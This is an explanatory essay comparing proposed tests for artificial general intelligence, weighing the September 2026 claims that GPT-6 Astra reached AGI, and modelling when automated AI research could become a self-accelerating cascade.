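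Evaluators first give the system several tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at a range of difficulties. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with a secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty.

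The profile postpones the choice of average, but anyone deciding whether the system is AGI still has to make it. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. Using this as the criterion for AGI would mean judging the system by its lowest percentile, because one faculty at or below the median would be enough to fail.

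Requiring an above-median score on all ten abilities would also be a harder test than matching the median person. If human abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would pass. They aren't independent, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong, and the scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would pass. More than 90% of people would fail this test of human-level generality, and it would be odd to conclude that they aren't generally intelligent.

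Burnell and colleagues propose the more careful of the two batteries, but their paper gives no scores for real systems, and its profiles are hypothetical. They say that good benchmarks are still missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When the paper appeared, they were working with academics to build tests with unpublished questions. The other battery has produced measurements but has no comparably large sample of people to compare them with. Burnell and colleagues themselves say that earlier efforts lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

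### Whether human test theory applies to machines

Factor analysis reveals how people differ. An ability that everyone has to the same degree won't show up as a factor, however important it is. For example, nearly every adult can recognize a room they have been in before, so test designers have little reason to test for it. A machine might lack such an ability, and a test battery designed to separate people could miss the gap.

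Abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines, as the example of the olympiad medal showed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that AI models' abilities rise with the computing power used to train them. This makes a model's abilities go together, but for a different reason than in people, and it doesn't show that a model which passes a test of planning could plan a wedding.

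Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, and that no other theory of human abilities has as much evidence as the one they use. They test narrow abilities separately so that a model can't pass by using a strength to cover a weakness. Burnell and colleagues concede more, saying that parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines and that machines will probably have abilities people don't. They describe their list as a starting point and say researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

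These replies are adequate for a modest use of the batteries. A system that does badly at something almost every adult can do lacks the breadth of a person, whatever theory the test came from. A high score is much weaker evidence of breadth, because it rules out only the gaps that psychologists have thought to look for. One would still want to see the system do unfamiliar things that nobody designed as a test.

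### Tests on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests AI on professional work instead of drawing on a theory of human abilities. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The occupations include software developers, lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, and one task is replying to a dissatisfied customer (TechRadar, *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*). The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

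Experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. CoinGeek, a news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the test came out in September 2025, winning or drawing 47% of the comparisons, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2.

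Because draws count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. If a fifth of the comparisons were draws, it would win 40% and draw 20%, for a score of 60%. The 47% score was therefore further below equality than it looked, but 71% is above equality unless draws are very common.

Even a clear majority of wins would leave a lot untested. The tasks ask for documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets, so the test can include a nurse's paperwork but not patient care. Each task also comes with a complete description, whereas a real employee often has to find out what the client wants, notice that a figure is out of date, or ask a colleague why the last plan failed. OpenAI has accepted this criticism and, according to BusinessGhana, plans later versions with more industries and interactive work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with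 more context, which suggests that finding context is a substantial part of the job.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. An AI judge decides which of two models did a task better, and the results produce Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with a rating of 1890. On a standard Elo scale, a model with a 400-point lead is favored by about ten to one in the next comparison. Buyers can use the ratings to choose a model, but the list includes no human professionals, so it can't show whether the best model is better or worse than a professional.

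The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, also tested paid work but gave very different results. AI agents received the client's brief and files for 240 freelance projects in fields like architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compared the results with the freelancer's work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is too old to describe the agents of late 2026, but the comparison with GDPval is still useful.

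The 47% and the 2.5% are compatible because the tests used different kinds of work. GDPval uses mostly office documents, which language models were already good at, and its tasks are smaller. Many of the freelance projects needed video, sound or three-dimensional models, and one corrupt file could make a client reject the whole project. Someone who had seen only one of the results might have thought that AI was about to replace professionals, or that it was useless, depending on which test it came from. Both tests used real paid work, so the use of such work is little evidence of how broad a test is.

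### A trial period for machines

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, proposes the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test resembles a trial period at a new job. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work that the candidate doesn't know about in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, receiving feedback throughout. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

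This test has two advantages over the others. Developers can't prepare a model for a task that nobody has published, and the candidate has to learn the job and remember what it learned the day before. The judge can find out whether a system's memory is good enough, even if it is only a workaround, without deciding what counts as memory. Ng also expects the test to serve as a check on companies that claim AGI by using a lower standard. He would welcome a competition that every system failed, because it might calm exaggerated expectations before they cause a collapse in investment.

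But he gives only an outline, with no results. He doesn't say how many jobs a system must do, who picks the judges, or how they should compare two call-centre operators who are good at different things.

The serious problem is the number of jobs that must be tested. A system that can do 90% of remote jobs would pass five randomly chosen trials in a row 59% of the time, so five passes are weak evidence that it can do nearly all of them. To be 95% confident that a system can do at least 95% of jobs, we would need 59 passes without a failure. If each trial lasts three days, that is 177 days of supervised work, plus the same amount for the human professionals. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford this, but it would have to repeat the trials with new jobs for every new model, because the old jobs would no longer be secret.

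### Which person, and whose questions?

Each test compares AI with a different kind of person. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, but they explain that scoring 100% means mastering everything in the battery, which few people with a degree would do. Burnell and colleagues use ordinary adults. *Levels of AGI* used skilled adults, so its 50th percentile in 2023 was a higher standard than Burnell and colleagues' 50th percentile in 2026. GDPval uses a specialist in each occupation.

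It would be strange to require a system to beat the specialist in all 44 occupations before calling it as general as a person, since no lawyer is also an expert nurse and mechanical engineer. A system could fall far short of that standard and still be broader than anyone alive. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this standard for AGI and say they want to compare a machine with an individual rather than with everyone's combined skills.

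The specialist is the right comparison when the question is whether AI can replace a profession. Outperforming most people at the job isn't enough, because employers hire specialists to do it. But people are general because many of them could learn to be a lawyer or a nurse, even though hardly anyone learns both. School exams and finished spreadsheets don't directly test this ability to learn. Ng's trial does, over a few days, and so would Burnell and colleagues' tests of learning once they exist.

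Another problem is that published questions get into training data. Several of the pass marks in *A Definition of AGI* refer to public datasets from 2021 or earlier, which every recent developer could have trained on, deliberately or not. Hendrycks and colleagues ask evaluators to reword the questions and try similar ones, and usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This works if the evaluator is careful, but readers have to decide for themselves whether to trust the evaluator.

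GDPval has the same weakness in a less obvious form. CoinGeek reports that the first results came from 220 tasks, the same number that OpenAI then released. Later models could train on the published set, although those tested in September 2025 could not have. OpenAI was also judging its own product against its competitors'. It ranked a rival's model first, which speaks well for the test, but relying on a company's good behaviour is a weak safeguard. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them but leaves outsiders unable to check their quality. Burnell and colleagues therefore want an independent third party to audit both the questions and the results.

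## What did the claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived rest on?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days its president and the head of Nvidia had both suggested that AGI had arrived. The best public evidence came from a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which Astra learned to play in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them. That is a remarkable ability, but neither man supplied the several further steps of argument needed to show that Astra's abilities are as broad as a person's.

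### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His other remarks that day were more hesitant. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he thought people would eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* cites a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

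He was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI around now: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He came closest to a criterion when he said a real AI should learn from its users and adapt to their needs, whether by changing its parameters or by writing notes to itself.

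The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the puzzle games, while Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions. Given that gap, someone who thinks either model could have been the first AGI is basing that judgment on something other than the games.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." In the rest of the post, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reproduces, he congratulated OpenAI, noted that it had taken four years to get from ChatGPT to Astra, and said that Astra had been trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more coming online next. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang deleted an earlier version that gave the number as 300,000. He was replying to the head of a company that builds data centres, according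 to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Huang's figures describe what went into Astra, not what it can do. He had also claimed in March that AGI had arrived, citing the success of the AI agent OpenClaw, and later called the milestone senseless on an earnings call (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived*). If AGI had arrived by March, Astra can't have been its arrival.

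In a review of the two claims published on 10 September, the AGI Society observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Both men's companies profit from excitement about AI, which is a reason to want evidence from someone else, and some such evidence existed.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how skilled it already is. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one has played it ten times and the other ten thousand times. The first person learned far more from each game, and we would expect that person to learn a different game faster too. A chess program that needed millions of practice games shows little intelligence by this standard, even if it beats everyone.

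Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests around this idea. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

His original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models did badly at this for years, until developers built models that reason at length before they answer. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. People take about five minutes to solve each one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

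The foundation came to suspect that some models owed their scores on both to practice. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. The model still used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, so it had probably seen plenty of ARC data in training. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which leaves the model much less to learn during the test.

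### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's answer, a benchmark of games. Each game, or "environment", appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do, or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things, and then use what they have learned on later levels that combine several rules. The games contain no words or cultural symbols, and nothing moves until the player does, so fast reflexes don't help.

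The foundation published 25 of the 135 environments as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. The rules of the private games overlap little with those of the public ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set.

To set a human standard, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with ten people on each game. A game could qualify if at least two of the ten finished it, though in many cases more did. The foundation's frequent statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore describes what the group could do between them, and a typical individual would finish fewer.

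The score depends on the number of actions. Thinking is free, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. If the typical person who completed a level took *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people keeps 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many would keep 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a player who masters the first three levels and then gets stuck can score at most 6/15, or 40%.

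Because the scoring squares efficiency, a model that finished every level of every game with five times as many actions as people would score only 4%. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model understood nothing. But the foundation found that the best models mostly either failed to understand a game or played it about as efficiently as people, so the scores probably give a fair idea of how many games a model worked out.

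### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level.

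This surprised the test's builders, who had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after the systems could solve the games. Astra's notes showed that it managed with so few by writing down each game's rules and the positions of objects in its own compact shorthand, then using that to plan several moves ahead.

Astra was efficient only in its use of moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas the human players cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

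### What the adapter changes

With the standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after every action and keeps only its visible notes. The adapter preserves the private reasoning between moves. It also uses "compaction", which means summarising the older parts of a long session so that the model can keep using them.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much it reasons. These are the scores in percent:

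| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. This suggests that, in the standard harness, Astra had more trouble retaining what it had worked out than working it out.

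OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows the 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement.

### Should the model or the whole system be judged?

ARC Prize had good reasons for starting with a bare harness. One is that a harness can contain human intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at a few of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it. A high average would have partly measured how clever the researchers were. A uniform harness also lets buyers and scientists compare models from different companies. ARC Prize still believes that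 a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not do.

OpenAI had made the opposite case in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it argued that benchmarks always measure a model together with its technical setup. A harness that discards a model's reasoning between moves is also a setup, and an odd one, because the human players could remember their thoughts. Human players also saw the games as coloured pictures, whereas the models received each frame as text, with 4,096 cells in a full grid. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the text format was not what held the models back, since the Duke harness succeeded with the same input. But that harness let the model process the grids with computer code, which may have made up for poor perception. *Transforming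 Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, not planning, governs results on the benchmark.

It seems right to count help from a harness if the help is general. OpenAI says that the two settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, and The Next Web notes that they are documented features any developer can use with OpenAI's models. They contain no hints about the games. People have continuous memory in everything they do, and a system that has it too should get credit for it. The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of what users can get from Astra, while the 62.7% score is the better measure of its lead over other models.

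Even that lead may come partly from the harness. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If that harness contains no strategies written for these games, an older model from another company already had much of the ability that people were calling AGI in September.

### Astra's results on office work

Other tests on OpenAI's launch page are closer to ordinary jobs, and Astra's scores on them were much lower. The last column shows the best score OpenAI lists for any Claude model.

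| Test | Type of task | Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Best Claude (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Office processes with many steps, across several applications | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 59.3 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | Using ordinary computer programs | 72.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 57.2 | not given | 65.0 |

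OpenAI tested its own models and reported the best result at any reasoning setting. It had an incentive to report high scores, so we can be fairly confident that Astra was not much better at these tasks than the table suggests. The OSWorld score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so Astra completed at most 72.6% of them and probably fewer.

These scores do not prove that Astra is worse than people at office work, because OpenAI lists no human scores beside them. A new employee might also fail more than half of the AutomationBench tasks. But anyone claiming that Astra is as capable as a person needs human scores to compare with Astra's.

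The testing company Artificial Analysis found less progress than OpenAI did. Astra scored 61 on its overall index, level with its predecessor, Sol, and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra made up far fewer facts than Sol but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. On GDPval-AA, the company's test of paid work, Astra rated roughly 80 Elo points below Sol. On a standard Elo scale, this means the judge would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 39% of the time.

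OpenAI also changed some of its figures after publishing them. The Next Web, citing *Fortune*'s comparison of archived pages, reports that Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back on launch day or soon after. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused the company of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9% on the published page, but this has an innocent explanation, since ARC Prize's table lists both scores at different reasoning settings. Picking the best of six runs makes a model look better, though here the worst of the six still scored 96.7%.

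### The tests nobody ran

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built the machine.

Other proposals on the Society's list demand much more than answers on a screen. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Robot Student Test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do paid human jobs. None of OpenAI's and ARC Prize's published results come from tests like these. Some of these tests would be unfair to a program without a body, but a degree course or a few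 months in an office job would not be.

The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. That same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem, but a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

The AGI Society notes that Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed as a test. Huang's post had named no test, but the case for Astra doesn't depend on the post, since ARC Prize's measurements were independent and exact.

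Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is one user's impression, so it is weak evidence. It is also a weak argument against AGI, because a system that could do everything one accomplished researcher can do would be about as general as a person.

### From puzzle games to any skill

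ARC Prize drew a narrower conclusion than Brockman or Huang. "We are not claiming that it is AGI," it wrote, adding that it had said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Walsh, an expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, said that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

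The games showed that a commercial model with general-purpose memory features can learn unfamiliar puzzles without instructions and in fewer moves than people. Critics who thought language models could never do this were wrong. But a system that was brilliant at grid games and mediocre at learning anything else would have got the same 99.9%, so the score doesn't show that Astra can learn *any* skill as efficiently as a person, as the foundation's own definition of AGI requires.

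There is some reason to think that Astra's ability is uneven in this way. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on the games in the same harness, but no higher on Artificial Analysis' broad index. This could be because OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, or because Astra is better at exploring and the index contains little that requires exploration. Keeping the test games secret stops a developer from training on those games but not on imitations of them, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to find out which explanation is right.

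Brockman and Huang could have avoided some of this trouble by naming a definition of AGI, but the familiar ones would have given their claims little support. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and no published result showed that Astra did. Agüera y Arcas holds that language models became AGI years ago, which would mean that AGI did not arrive in September. Chen and colleagues had already declared in February, based on older models, that AI had reached human-level intelligence.

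The research firm Forrester did better in one respect, because it had published its criteria before Astra came out. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester notes that it had predicted a first stage, "competent AGI", would come between 2026 and 2030, and it considers that stage to be under way. But a system at this stage only has to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", so the criteria leave out the generality that AGI is named for.

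## What separates a self-feeding cascade from fast progress?

For a year or two, a self-feeding cascade might look the same on a graph as progress that companies buy with more chips and researchers. If the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing, ordinary progress would slow down, while a self-feeding cascade would continue and speed up. That would require AI's help with AI research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists can write this condition in one line of algebra, but it is much harder to measure whether AI research meets it.

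### Hanson and Yudkowsky on recursion

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that improvements often feed further improvements but hardly ever lead to an explosion. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that makes tools for making better tools and keeps them to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

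Hanson's general objection was that dozens of factors in an economy speed one another up all the time. "Yet usually it all adds up to exponential growth," he wrote. He meant that growth usually continues at a constant percentage, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two of these factors and ignores the rest, including diminishing returns, can write equations in which growth becomes infinite.

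Yudkowsky agreed that feedback need not cause acceleration. He thought the important question was whether the feedback was strong and kept repeating. In his example, a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead owned $100,000 in bonds paying 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his savings would grow by 4% a year, and each year's gain would be larger than the last. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was like the man with the single bond, because his inventions did too little to help him invent faster.

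One can test the strength of a loop by changing its output and measuring how the rate of progress changes. Yudkowsky imagined making Intel's chip engineers use computers from ten years earlier. He guessed that the doubling time of computing power would go from 18 months to perhaps 19, so the loop from better chips to better chip design was weak. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, the loop would be very strong. The first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine, and the third four and a half.

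A reader who had worked at Intel disputed the guess. He said chip designers rely so heavily on simulations that design cycles would speed up or slow down almost in proportion to the available computing power. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea they relied on simulations so much. His test was good, but he misjudged the result for one of the world's best-known companies. Outsiders can easily make the same mistake when they estimate how strong the feedback is inside AI companies.

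### The growth equation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models the loop with a standard equation from the economics of innovation, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is software capability. In the simplest version, *A* measures efficiency, so it doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of an equally able AI on the same chips. *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant *k* sets the overall pace.

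The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it improve only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve. If β were 0, ideas would never get harder to find.

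While people do the research, research effort *E* depends on hiring. If effort grows by a steady percentage each year, software's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of effort. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative effort doubles software once if *r* is 1 and twice if *r* is 2. This progress can be very fast, but it slows when hiring slows.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers, so *E* = *c* × *A*, where the constant *c* depends on the hardware. Substituting this into the equation gives

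growth rate of *A* = *k* × (*c* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(−β) = *k* × *c*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

The last exponent determines whether the growth rate rises or falls as *A* rises. It rises if λ is larger than β, so progress accelerates without any new chips or staff, and it falls if λ is smaller. Since β is positive, λ > β means the same as *r* > 1. Good's "unquestionably" therefore needs a condition, since even fully automated research accelerates only if software more than doubles for each doubling of research effort.

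### Two worked cases

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). When β is 1, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ is 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long if λ is 0.8.

| Doubling of *A* | Months it takes if λ = 1.2 | Months it takes if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 20.9 |
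| 6th | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 41.8 |
| **All ten** | **69** | **242** |

Software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in under six years when λ is 1.2, but the same improvement takes about 20 years when λ is 0.8. Both cases have full automation and feedback at every step. They are hard to tell apart early on, because the first two doublings in efficiency take 22 months when λ is 1.2 and 26 months when it is 0.8.

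We can tell from *r* alone whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly, because that depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also works through a more extreme case with Whitfill's figures, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These make *r* about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. A λ above 1 is surprising because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Jones's model assumes that λ is at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way. The estimate may be high because research staff and computing power have grown together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from added computing power.

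### What limits do to the accelerating case

When λ = 1.2, the doubling times add up to no more than about 93 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good in under eight years, so something would have to stop the growth before then.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the absurd result to the assumption that feedback acts continuously. Someone has to design, train and deploy an AI before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, even an hour, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, so *A* stays finite no matter how large each improvement is.

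Capability can reach infinity in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that period. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on fit into two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't fit into any finite period, because their sum grows without limit. The size of each gain hardly matters by comparison. Ord shows that tiny, shrinking gains can add up to infinity if the rounds shorten quickly enough, and that even gigantic gains can't unless the rounds do.

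Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. An AI might improve its own harness in seconds, but improving the main phase of its training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. He therefore expects that any explosion would go through phases. Progress would first grow at its human-driven rate, then accelerate as AI shortened the loop, then settle at a much faster steady rate once the loop could get no shorter. Finally, it would level off as the software ran out of room for improvement.

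A limit that keeps software efficiency from becoming infinite may still allow an enormous change. Suppose that in the λ = 1.2 case no doubling could take less than a month. That limit would not slow progress until the 19th doubling, when software would already be more than 250,000 times as efficient as at the start. But if the best possible software were only a thousand times better than today's, the cascade would end after ten doublings.

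Ord also shows why nobody can prove from a short stretch of data that an explosion is under way. Different equations can agree over the range that researchers have observed and then separate. He treats evidence that returns currently exceed the threshold as a reason to expect an explosion, but a limited one, and he would also want to know whether the returns are rising and how far generation times can fall. (He uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases as λ/β.)

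### Is the feedback strong enough now?

People still do part of AI research, so research effort rises by a smaller percentage than *A*. Let *s* be the percentage by which effort rises when *A* rises by 1%. Full automation on fixed chips makes *s* equal to 1. With partial automation, growth accelerates by itself only if *r* × *s*, the strength of the loop, exceeds 1. The same threshold applies to *k* in Fermi's reactor.

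In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated this strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They set *r* at about 1 because AI training efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. (They measure *A* by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, not to run it.) They then split *s* into two steps, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, doubling the computing power used in training goes with a gain of about 4.5 index points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. For the loop to reach its threshold, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

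They then compared this threshold with what AI companies have reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. In a more recent survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which means the loop had roughly 60% of the strength needed to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

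Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Labour is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive would increase total research effort by less. Both corrections weaken the loop further. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect per point has been increasing. If productivity went from twice to four times its original level during the last five of the 16 points, each of those five points raised it by about 15%.

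The estimate of *r* matters at least as much, and it has no error bars. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient. Some cover only pretraining (the first and usually largest phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), and others cover all of training. The last two columns below show the results of their formula for each estimate, assuming research effort triples every year.

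| Efficiency gain per year | What it covers | *r* | Extra effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the threshold falls to 7%, below the engineers' 9%. The conclusion that progress was not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimate of efficiency is right. Research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share is, but if total effort has been growing faster than threefold each year, *r* is lower than in the table.

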